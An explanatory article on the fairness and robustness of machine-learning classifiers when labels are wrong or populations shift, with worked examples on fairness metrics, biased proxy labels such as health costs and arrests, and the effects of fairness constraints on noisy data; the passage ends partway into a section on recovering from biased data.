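# Fairness and reliability of machine learning when training data are noisy or changing

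## What does a fairness or robustness guarantee assume about the data?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, or X-rays into those that show a fracture and those that do not. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use classifiers to help make decisions about people. Developers often test them for fairness, meaning that benefits and errors fall evenly across groups such as men and women, or for robustness, meaning that the classifier works acceptably for every group and not just on average. An unchanged classifier can pass either test and then fail it in use if some labels in the test data are wrong, the population changes after the test, or an organisation changes how it collects and cleans its records.

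### Learning by minimizing average loss

Developers build most classifiers by supervised learning, that is, from examples that come with answers. Each record describes one person through features (income, age, past debts) and carries a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty, small when the prediction matches the label and larger when it does not, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty over all the records as small as possible. With features $x_i$, labels $y_i$, parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$, it looks for

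$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization. The average over the records stands in for the average over the whole population, which nobody can compute.

The best possible classifier depends on the choice of loss. If all mistakes are equally bad, it marks a person positive whenever the probability of a positive outcome, given that person's features, is above one half. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes. In a lending example from the chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so a loan is worth making only when the chance of repayment is above six in seven, or about 86%.

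Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in small groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image model trained on average loss then classified 97.3% of new images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. This gap did not appear in the training data, where the model was at least 99.9% accurate in every group.

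### The measures, on a worked example

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a disease and are therefore truly positive. The share of truly positive people in a group is its prevalence, here 20%. A positive prediction leads to a follow-up appointment. In each group, the model marks 160 of the 200 people with the disease as positive, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80, and 80 of the 800 healthy people as positive, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10. Group membership is the protected attribute, the characteristic by which the fairness test compares people.

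In the table $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $G$ the group, and 1 means positive.

| Measure | What has to be equal in every group | Value in A and in B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | positive prediction rate, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid G)$ | 240 of 1,000 = 24% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ | 160 of 200 = 0.80 |
| Equalized odds | TPR, and also FPR, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ | 0.80, and 80 of 800 = 0.10 |
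| Predictive parity | share of positive predictions that are correct, $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G)$ | 160 of 240 = 67% |

All four measures hold. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, and it doesn't require equality between groups. The model correctly classifies 160 sick and 720 healthy people in each group, so its accuracy is 88% in both, and so is its worst-group accuracy. This figure depends on how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues split the data by label as well as by attribute, and with that split the worst group here would be the sick people, at 80%.

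Each measure misses problems that another detects. Suppose the hospital kept the model for group A but picked 240 people from group B at random. Demographic parity would still hold, at 24% each, but only about 48 of the 200 sick people in B would get an appointment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises this objection to demographic parity and proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. But a model that marks nobody positive satisfies both of these, because its TPR and FPR are zero in both groups. It is also 80% accurate, even though it finds none of the sick people.

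Which fairness measure to require depends on who is harmed by a mistake. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

Prevalence $p$ links the measures to one another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write the two quantities that depend on it as

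$$\text{positive prediction rate} = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \text{share correct} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

In the example these come to $0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24$ and $0.16/0.24 = 0.67$. Since $p$ appears in both formulas, two groups with the same TPR and FPR but different prevalence will get different positive prediction rates and different shares of correct positives, unless the model is perfect or performs at chance. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the second formula to show that if positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups and prevalence differs, the groups' error rates cannot all match. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and predictive parity can still hold together at unequal prevalence if the false positive rates are allowed to differ.

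### A guarantee is about a distribution

Eight counts, four for each group, were enough to work out every figure above. A fairness test sees nothing else: it depends on how predictions, labels and group membership occur together in one population. Statisticians describe such a population as a probability distribution, which one can picture as a table with a row for every kind of person and a weight for how common that kind is. Write $D$ for the distribution and $f$ for the classifier. A guarantee of equal opportunity then has the form

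$$|\text{TPR}_A(f; D) - \text{TPR}_B(f; D)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, perhaps 0.05. A fairness constraint adds this condition to training, so that the algorithm minimizes average loss only among models that meet it. If $D$ changes, the left-hand side can change while $f$ stays exactly as it was.

Developers cannot observe $D$ directly, so they estimate the rates from a sample. The standard theory treats each record as an independent draw from $D$ with the correct label. Hardt and colleagues assume labelled samples that also record the protected attribute, use them both to build the classifier and to test it, and set sampling error aside by taking the distribution as known. That last assumption is unrealistic for small groups. In the worked example, each TPR is estimated from 200 people, and if both groups had a true TPR of exactly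 0.80, their measured TPRs would still differ by more than five percentage points in about one test sample in five. A larger sample reduces this error, but it does not correct systematically wrong labels or a sample of people who differ from those the model will be used on.

A robustness guarantee covers a set of distributions. In the version Sagawa and colleagues use, the set contains every possible mixture of the known groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. In a town with 1,900 people from group A and 100 from group B, accuracy would still be at least 88%. The guarantee allows any weights but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. The training method also requires developers to know which group every training record belongs to.

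The guarantees assume that the labels and group records are correct, that the model is used on the same population the sample came from, and that the way the data are produced doesn't change.

### Correct labels and correct group records

The true label is what is actually true of a person, and the recorded label is what appears in the dataset. Label noise is any difference between the two, and it violates the first assumption.

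Random noise affects every record with the same probability. A clerk produces random noise by occasionally pressing the wrong key when entering test results, regardless of the patient. If the clerk gets one entry in ten wrong, then in group A of the example, 20 truly positive people are recorded as negative and 80 truly negative people are recorded as positive.

With biased noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the group, the class or other features. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case. A doctor reading scans will miss faint tumours more often than obvious ones, so patients with faint tumours are more often labelled healthy.

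The noise rates are the probability that a truly positive person is recorded as negative and the probability that a truly negative person is recorded as positive. Methods for coping with noise commonly require the two rates to add up to less than one. If they added up to exactly one, say 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, everyone would have a 30% chance of a positive record regardless of their true label, so the recorded label would carry no information about the true one.

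Other papers divide noise more finely. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls random noise symmetric noise, and separates noise that varies only with the true class from noise that varies with the individual case. The last two are both biased noise in the sense used here. Another set of names for the three types, such as "noisy at random", comes from the study of missing data, though *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that this three-way split is not universally accepted. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) illustrates the practical difference by contrasting the careless slips of paid online labellers, which are probably easy to fix, with examples that are hard for any human to judge, which seem harder to fix.

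Demographic parity depends only on predictions and group membership, so wrong labels affect it differently from the other three measures, which also need the true label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that reliable true labels are not always available in practice.

All four measures require data on who belongs to which group, and people's answers depend on the options a form offers. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning* discusses a newspaper comparison of the racial make-up of American colleges between 1980 and 2015, which did not account for the "multiracial" category introduced in 2008. Some students who would once have ticked "Black" or "White" may have ticked the new box, so part of the apparent change in a group's share could come from the change in the form.

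### The same population

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Traditional fairness methods typically assume that there is none, according to the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024). *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) observes that the standard definitions of fairness also refer to one fixed distribution, although organisations often use a model in another region, in a later year or at a different institution. Four kinds of shift matter most.

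- Prevalence shift: the positive outcome becomes more or less common within a group, while positive cases look as they did before, and so do negative ones. In an example from Asiaee and Aryan, a hospital trains a model on data from 2019, and by 2023 the disease has become much more common in one group of patients. Its symptoms are the same.
- Covariate shift: the mix of features changes, but the relation of features to outcome does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, imagines a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons.
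- Demographic shift: the sizes of the groups change and each group stays the same inside. A clinic with equal numbers of younger and older patients might find, once a retirement village opens nearby, that most of its patients are old.
- Concept shift: the relation between features and outcome changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a program that has learned the right word in one place will get it wrong in another.

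The direction of cause and effect is a rough guide to which of the first two to assume. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing, and prevalence shift is the natural assumption. Where the features cause the outcome, covariate shift is more plausible. The categories overlap, though. When a disease becomes more common, a patient with a cough is more likely to have it, so a prevalence shift usually also changes how the outcome depends on the features. Usage also varies. The 2024 survey counts any change in the mix of features as covariate shift, even if the outcome no longer depends on them in the same way.

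All four kinds of shift break the assumption of a constant population, and some measures withstand a given shift better than others. But no guarantee can cover every shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example, in which the animals look the same as before but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No amount of new unlabeled pictures would reveal the change. Any guarantee about a future population must therefore specify something that stays the same.

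### A fixed way of making the data

The data pipeline covers the steps from collecting records to training, including labelling, merging, cleaning, filling gaps, selecting and refreshing. A change in any step can alter the data even if the people are the same, and sometimes causes concept shift. For example, when doctors adopt new criteria for a mental illness, a patient's label can go from negative to positive though their health has not changed. From the records alone, this can be hard to tell apart from a real change in patients' health or a change in how often doctors record the wrong diagnosis.

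Sometimes training data differ from the data in real use from the start. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. It had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two sets of samples almost perfectly, but the students also differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. According to the chapter, a classifier trained on these samples would probably break down on real patients.

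A model's predictions can also change the data. The usual theory assigns each combination of features and outcome a fixed probability, so it assumes that a prediction cannot influence the outcome it predicts. *Classification* points out that this assumption is often false. A school that predicts which students are likely to drop out will presumably try to help them. If the help works, some of the students with the highest predicted risk will stay, and the next year's records will show them as high-risk students who did not drop out.

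## How do wrong labels get into training data, and does it matter whom they affect?

Developers rarely have true labels for what they want to predict. A hospital wants to know how sick a patient will become and a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime, but their databases hold bills, test results and arrests. Even when these records are accurate, they can be the wrong labels for illness or crime. Other errors occur when people labeling data by hand misread an image or a sentence.

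### Health costs used for health need

US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme.

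The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions against 3.8 at the threshold for automatic selection. This difference arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the algorithm's own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong.

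The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions, and how many of them were Black.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
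| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the spending. The paper's larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise. In that one, the researchers kept the original scores and swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

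The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because patients need to see a doctor to be diagnosed.

### Missed diagnoses

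Developers of models that predict an illness such as sepsis often take the labels from laboratory results and count untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. But as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out, a negative label may then mean only that nobody tested the patient.

In the worked example from the previous section, groups A and B each had 200 sick people among 1,000. Suppose doctors test 180 of the sick people in A but only 120 of those in B, and the tests are perfect. The records will show 18% of A and 12% of B as sick. The noise rate among people who are actually sick is 10% in A and 40% in B.

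This difference does not always make a model worse for one group. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out when it does, measuring how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If the groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for given features, the model cannot tell them apart, so it understates risk equally for both and no performance gap opens. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that there is still no gap when the mix of features differs, as long as doctors undertest only the group at lower risk. A gap can open if doctors undertest the group at higher risk, or if they undertest when the same symptoms mean different risks in the two groups, as may be the case for heart disease in women and men.

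*Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, used records of emergency visits at two US teaching hospitals to compare testing rates for Black and White patients matched by age, sex, complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered a complete blood count for 63.0% of the White patients and 61.3% of the Black patients, and a blood culture, which detects serious infection, for 10.3% and 9.5%. Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The second hospital showed similar differences. The gaps are small and differ in direction, so a model could understate Black patients' risk of infection without understating their risk of a heart attack. Nobody knows the true diagnoses of the untested patients, so the size of the effect on any model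 is unknown.

### Arrest used for crime

Courts and prisons use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Developers usually train and test these tools on arrest records, because nobody has a record of all crimes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

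Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this matters for four tools in current use. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate each tool's score for 10,000 people, then compared Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Black people scored slightly higher, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

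The researchers then tried to match people on crimes committed. National surveys ask people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and ask victims about other offences and whether an arrest followed. From these surveys the researchers estimated arrest rates by race, sex and age, and used the relation

$$\text{crimes} = \frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}.$$

If police make an arrest for 10% of one group's offences and 5% of another's, a hundred arrests correspond to 1,000 offences in the first group and 2,000 in the second. The researchers randomly assigned the estimated unobserved crimes to people within each group, giving more to those with more arrests, and repeated the matching. The gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. It stayed large under other assumptions, but the researchers had to apply national arrest rates to one county and had no data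 on how unobserved crimes are spread among individuals. They found no such increase for Hispanic people, possibly because the victim survey included too few of them to estimate separate arrest rates.

Arrest data can understate violent offending by Black people. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape. Geography explained much of the gap. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but about half of Tennessee's simple assaults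 with a Black offender took place in Memphis, against 5% of those with a White offender. A model trained on such arrests would tend to understate the risk of violence by Black offenders, whereas one trained on drug arrests would probably overstate their risk of drug offences. The study's data also omit crimes that nobody reported.

Writing about COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that re-arrest is a racially biased outcome and that models trained on it make the bias worse. They argue that people who object that fairness lowers accuracy are measuring accuracy against the wrong label. This is a good reason to doubt the objection, but it does not show that a fairer model predicts crime better, and the article acknowledges that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist.

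Tools that predict re-arrest remain common in courts and prisons, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). Evaluators often call such a tool objective because it makes the same prediction for two people with the same age, gender and arrest record. This resembles Zilka and colleagues' first comparison, in which the gap looked small.

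### Annotator mistakes and errors in test sets

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, labeled by the objects they show, that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of the 50,000 images commonly used for testing. They used an algorithm to flag 5,440 images whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged image, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

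By this standard 2,916 labels, or 5.8%, were wrong. In 1,428 cases most workers preferred the label the algorithm suggested. In another 597, both labels applied, so the original was incomplete. For the rest, neither label fitted or the workers could not agree. The researchers concluded that most of the errors they found were systematic. For example, an annotator is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player.

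They repeated the check on nine other datasets of images, text and sound. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average, with wide variation:

- 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits
- 2.9% in a set of film reviews from IMDB
- 3.9% in a set of Amazon product reviews
- 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches

The true rates are probably higher, since the workers saw only examples the algorithm had flagged. The figures describe ten datasets as they were in 2021 and may not hold for newer ones.

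Errors in a test set can make a worse model look better. In the image datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied closely, correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest, but the larger models had reproduced more of the systematic labelling mistakes. With slightly more wrong labels, a small model would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels while losing to it on the original ones. Wrong test labels can also distort the error rates in a fairness audit. Northcutt and colleagues did not break the label errors down by groups of people, so their results cannot show whether an audit on such data would favour one group.

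### Testing whether it matters whom the errors affect

The size of the error in health costs, diagnoses and arrests depends on who a person is. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They used 15 tabular datasets on health, credit, education and public benefits, each with between 2,220 and 4 million records. They changed some of the labels, trained 22 kinds of classifier, and compared them with the same classifiers trained on the original labels. Their benchmark has six ways of adding noise.

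| Type of noise | Which labels may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any, with equal probability | a clerk mistypes a credit record |
| Conditional feature | those of people with one characteristic | poor people with hypertension go undiagnosed |
| Correlated feature | those of people with two characteristics at once | people who are both elderly and from a low-income area |
| Concatenated feature | those of cases with either of two characteristics | colleges with many veterans or extreme admission rates |
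| Temporal | any, with a probability that depends on age or date | older loan records contain more typing errors |
| Class-conditional | any, with a probability that depends on the true label | people who receive food stamps are more often recorded wrongly than people who do not |

Most of the experiments used either random noise or a combination of conditional and class-conditional noise, in which labels change mainly in one direction and only within one group.

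Random label noise had little effect on the accuracy of the best models. CatBoost, a popular program for data in tables, was 85.1% accurate on average with the original labels and 83.6% accurate when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in the best models up to 40% noise, but a significant loss at 50%. Even below 50% noise, CatBoost's AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 84.0% to 78.8%, and a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, lost more than five points of accuracy.

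Simple algebra helps to explain this resilience. Let $p$ be the true probability that people with certain features are positive, and let $r$ be the noise rate. The share of them recorded as positive is then

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = r + (1-2r)\,p.$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when $p$ is. With 40% noise, a group of people with a 90% chance of being positive will have 58% positive labels, and a group with a 10% chance will have 42%. A model with enough data would still classify both correctly. At 50% noise, every group has 50% positive labels, so a model can't learn anything from them.

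Real groups are limited in size, so random noise can still hurt a group with few positive cases. Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 20 who are truly positive, and 10% of labels are wrong. About two of the 20 become negative and 98 of the 980 others become positive, so only 18 of the 116 recorded positives are correct. In a group of the same size with 500 true positives, 450 of the 500 recorded positives would be correct. Jackson and colleagues think this imbalance is one reason random noise sometimes widened the gaps between groups. In a dataset on college completion, 30% random noise nearly doubled the support vector machine's gap in equalized odds between veterans and non-veterans, from 0.065 to 0.124. In a dataset on hospital readmission, the same amount of noise slightly narrowed the gap between groups.

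**Biased noise.** In the next experiments, Jackson and colleagues applied a noise rate of 30% inside one group in each dataset, such as people in poverty, older patients or a racial group, and left all other labels unchanged. This affected about 7% of labels overall but harmed fairness more than much larger amounts of random noise. The equal opportunity gap grew by 0.216 on average, which is like missing an extra 22 of every 100 truly positive people in one group and none in the other. For some models, the equalized odds gap grew by as much as 0.348 and the demographic parity gap by up to 0.143. Predictive parity changed a lot in some models and hardly at all in others.

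The same algebra shows why. In the hypertension dataset, the researchers changed labels only from positive to negative, and only for people in poverty. If they change 30% of that group's positive labels, a person in poverty whose true probability of hypertension is $p$ is recorded as positive with probability $0.7p$, which is above one half only when $p$ is above 0.71. A model that fits these records perfectly would therefore predict hypertension above a true probability of 71% for people in poverty and 50% for everyone else. More data with the same errors would not help, because the model already fits the recorded labels.

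Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. With data on public health coverage and on income, biased noise made the neural network ResNet much less fair while barely changing its AUC. The clearest case was a dataset of 1.3 million people used to predict unemployment. The researchers made people in one racial group more likely to be wrongly recorded as unemployed. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, but the equal opportunity gap for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached about 0.79. Very few people in the data are unemployed, so a model that marked nobody as unemployed would also be about 97% accurate and have no gap. The near-zero gaps that some models showed before the researchers added noise may therefore not be a sign of fairness.

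### Which models resisted biased noise

Jackson and colleagues compared two families of models. Boosting models, such as XGBoost, build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight each feature. Boosting models were more consistent under random noise. Under biased noise, a transformer designed for tables had a higher best AUC than XGBoost on 10 of 13 datasets and lost a third less AUC on average. But its results varied much more with its settings, so a developer who tuned it badly could do worse than with XGBoost.

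The researchers' explanation is an untested hypothesis. A boosting model builds its trees greedily, choosing at each step the split that most improves the fit to the recorded labels. If the wrong labels correlate with poverty, splitting on poverty will improve the fit, and the model may build the error into its predictions. Attention might let a transformer give less weight to the corrupted features.

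Models designed for fairness did not solve the problem, although the researchers gave them the characteristic that the noise followed. The best of three methods lost at most 3.6% of its AUC, but its initial AUC was 24% lower than CatBoost's. In another, which enforced equalized odds during training, the equal opportunity gap grew by 169%. In experiments with more complex noise, fairness constraints helped only when they covered the characteristic that the errors followed.

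Noise also hurt methods meant to protect the worst-served group. On the unemployment data, a version of group DRO that treats each combination of group and label as a separate group had almost no fairness gap before the researchers added noise. The noise increased its gaps by about 0.9, among the largest increases in the experiment.

### Noise added to labels that may already be wrong

The main weakness of *Fault Lines* is that the researchers added errors to datasets whose original labels may already be wrong. The hypertension data, for example, come from a health survey, and people who rarely see a doctor may not know they have high blood pressure. If poor people were already underdiagnosed, a model trained on the "clean" labels would also miss some of them, and the benchmark would count those misses as correct predictions. The rise of 0.216 measures the effect of the added noise and could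 understate or overstate the total unfairness in real use. The researchers also chose the 30% noise rate so that the effect would be large enough to measure.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) also uses artificial errors, citing the difficulty of obtaining real datasets with known errors. Northcutt and colleagues describe a choice between adding artificial errors to clean data and using real errors but measuring accuracy on a test set that also has errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could avoid much of this difficulty because they had separate evidence of how sick the patients were, in addition to the recorded label, which was cost.

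## Does a fairness constraint still work when labels or group records are wrong?

A fairness constraint compares groups using recorded labels, some of which may be wrong. Whether it still helps depends largely on the direction of the errors. An equal opportunity constraint can work even when many positives in one group are recorded as negatives, but it can do harm when negatives are recorded as positives.

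### How wrong labels distort a measured TPR

To measure a group's TPR, an auditor takes everyone with a positive record and counts how many of them the model marks positive. Suppose that a share $h$ of these people are truly negative. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the prediction given the true label, so that the model marks healthy people with wrong records positive as often as other healthy people. Then

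$$\text{measured TPR} = (1-h)\,\text{TPR} + h\,\text{FPR}.$$

In the worked example, groups A and B each have 200 sick people among 1,000, and the model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both. If the hospital wrongly records 10% of B's healthy people as sick, B has 280 recorded positives, of whom 80 are healthy, so $h$ is about 0.29. The model flags 160 of the 200 sick people and 8 of the 80 healthy ones, which gives B a measured TPR of 168/280, or 0.60. The true TPR is still 0.80 in both groups, so the 20-point gap the auditor measures comes entirely from the recording errors.

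Such errors matter more when positives are rare. If only 1% of group B had the disease, the same noise rate would reduce the measured TPR to 0.16.

Recording sick people as healthy does not have this effect. Suppose doctors miss 80 of B's 200 sick people, as in the testing example of the previous section. The 120 recorded positives are all truly sick, so $h$ is zero and the measured TPR is correct. The measured FPR is too high, because the people recorded as healthy include 80 sick people, most of whom the model marks positive.

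| Records for group B | Recorded positives | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 80 healthy people recorded as sick | 280 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80 sick people recorded as healthy | 120 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

### What the constraint does to both groups

Suppose the hospital trains its model to have equal measured TPRs while 80 healthy people in B are wrongly recorded as positive. The model was already fair, but it fails this test because its measured TPR is 0.60 in B and 0.80 in the other group. It could pass in two simple ways.

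One option is to mark more people in B. If the model also marks a random half of the remaining people in B, its measured TPR there rises to 0.80 and its true TPR rises to 0.90, but 360 more healthy people get a follow-up appointment they don't need.

The other option is to mark fewer people in A. If the model cancels a quarter of its positive predictions in A at random, its TPR there falls to 0.60. This adds only 20 errors to the recorded total, compared with 268 for marking more people in B, so an algorithm that minimizes recorded errors would choose it. Group A, whose records are all correct, would lose 40 of its 160 correct diagnoses. The true TPRs, which were equal before, would be 0.60 in A and 0.80 in B.

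Real training algorithms usually move thresholds instead of choosing people at random, which reduces accuracy less. But they still have to raise the rate in B or lower it in A, even though neither group had a problem to begin with.

### Two counterexamples

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* gives two small examples of such harm. In each, two yes-or-no features divide people into four kinds, and a single rule applies to both groups.

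**Harm to the group with correct labels.** In this example, a person is truly positive exactly when the first feature is present. Group A has 25 people of each kind and correct labels. Group B has 100 of each kind, and 70% of its truly negative people are wrongly recorded as positive. The perfect rule, which marks people with the first feature, has a measured TPR of 100% in A and 59% in B, so the constraint excludes it. A rule can meet the constraint only if it marks truly negative people as often as truly positive ones, which makes its accuracy in A 50%.

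Marking everyone positive meets the constraint with fewer recorded errors (110 against 250) than the rule the paper presents as the best available, which has a measured TPR of 50% in both groups. Because B is four times as large as A, training without the constraint would also mark everyone positive, so in this version the noise alone causes the damage. The constraint is clearly the cause if the groups are the same size. With 400 people in each, unconstrained training finds the perfect rule, while constrained training marks everyone positive and halves the accuracy in both groups.

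**Parity that exists only in the records.** In this example, group A has 400 people and group B has 600, and half of each group is truly positive. Group A's labels are all correct, but in group B a quarter of the true positives and a quarter of the true negatives are mislabeled. The people fall into four kinds, one of which is truly negative in A but truly positive in B, so no single rule for both groups can classify everyone correctly.

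| Shared rule | Measured TPR, A and B | True TPR, A and B | Accuracy, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a constraint | 100% and 50% | 100% and 67% | 100% and 83% |
| Best with equal measured TPR | 50% and 50% | 50% and 67% | 50% and 83% |

An auditor would see perfect parity in the second row, but the true TPRs are 1/2 in A and 2/3 in B. The constraint halves the accuracy in A and does not help B, where the model still misses 100 of the 300 truly positive people. Using a separate, perfect rule for each group would also fail the test, because the measured TPRs would be 100% and 75%.

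The paper also proves three general results.

- Suppose that two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random noise. If a model treats the groups alike and has equal measured TPRs, its TPR must equal its FPR, so it is no better than chance. This follows from the formula above, since the two measured rates can be equal only if $h(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = 0$.
- If the noise rates are the same in every group, a model that meets equalized odds on the recorded labels also meets it on the true ones.
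- If the noise rates differ between groups, a model that meets equalized odds on the recorded labels fails it on the true ones, unless it performs at chance on the recorded labels.

The proofs of the two results about equalized odds assume that, once the recorded label is known, the prediction gives no further information about the true label. This strong assumption fails in the paper's own example of false parity, where the formula in the proof gives B a true TPR of 0.42 instead of 0.67. If errors are instead independent of the prediction given the true label, both results still hold when the groups have equal prevalence, though the size of the gap changes. They can fail when prevalence differs. For example, if a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in every group, and 10% of all labels are wrong, its measured TPR is 0.58 in a group where 20% of people are positive and 0.73 in a group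 where half are.

The researchers also tested the effect on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They changed 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's alone. An equal opportunity constraint then narrowed the true gap in TPR from 4.7 to 1.8 points, but the men's FPR rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women.

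A separate experiment required equalized odds to within two points. When the model was trained on the original labels, its largest gap on new data was 0.5 points. The gap rose to 3.9 points with noise in 10% of the women's labels and to 7.2 points with noise in 30%. At the lower noise rate, accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%, which would have given little warning of the larger gap.

### When a constraint recovers the best model

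Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training with an equal opportunity constraint can find the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels, even though ordinary training does not. Their model assumes that group A's labels are correct and that each truly positive person in group B is equally likely to be mislabeled as negative.

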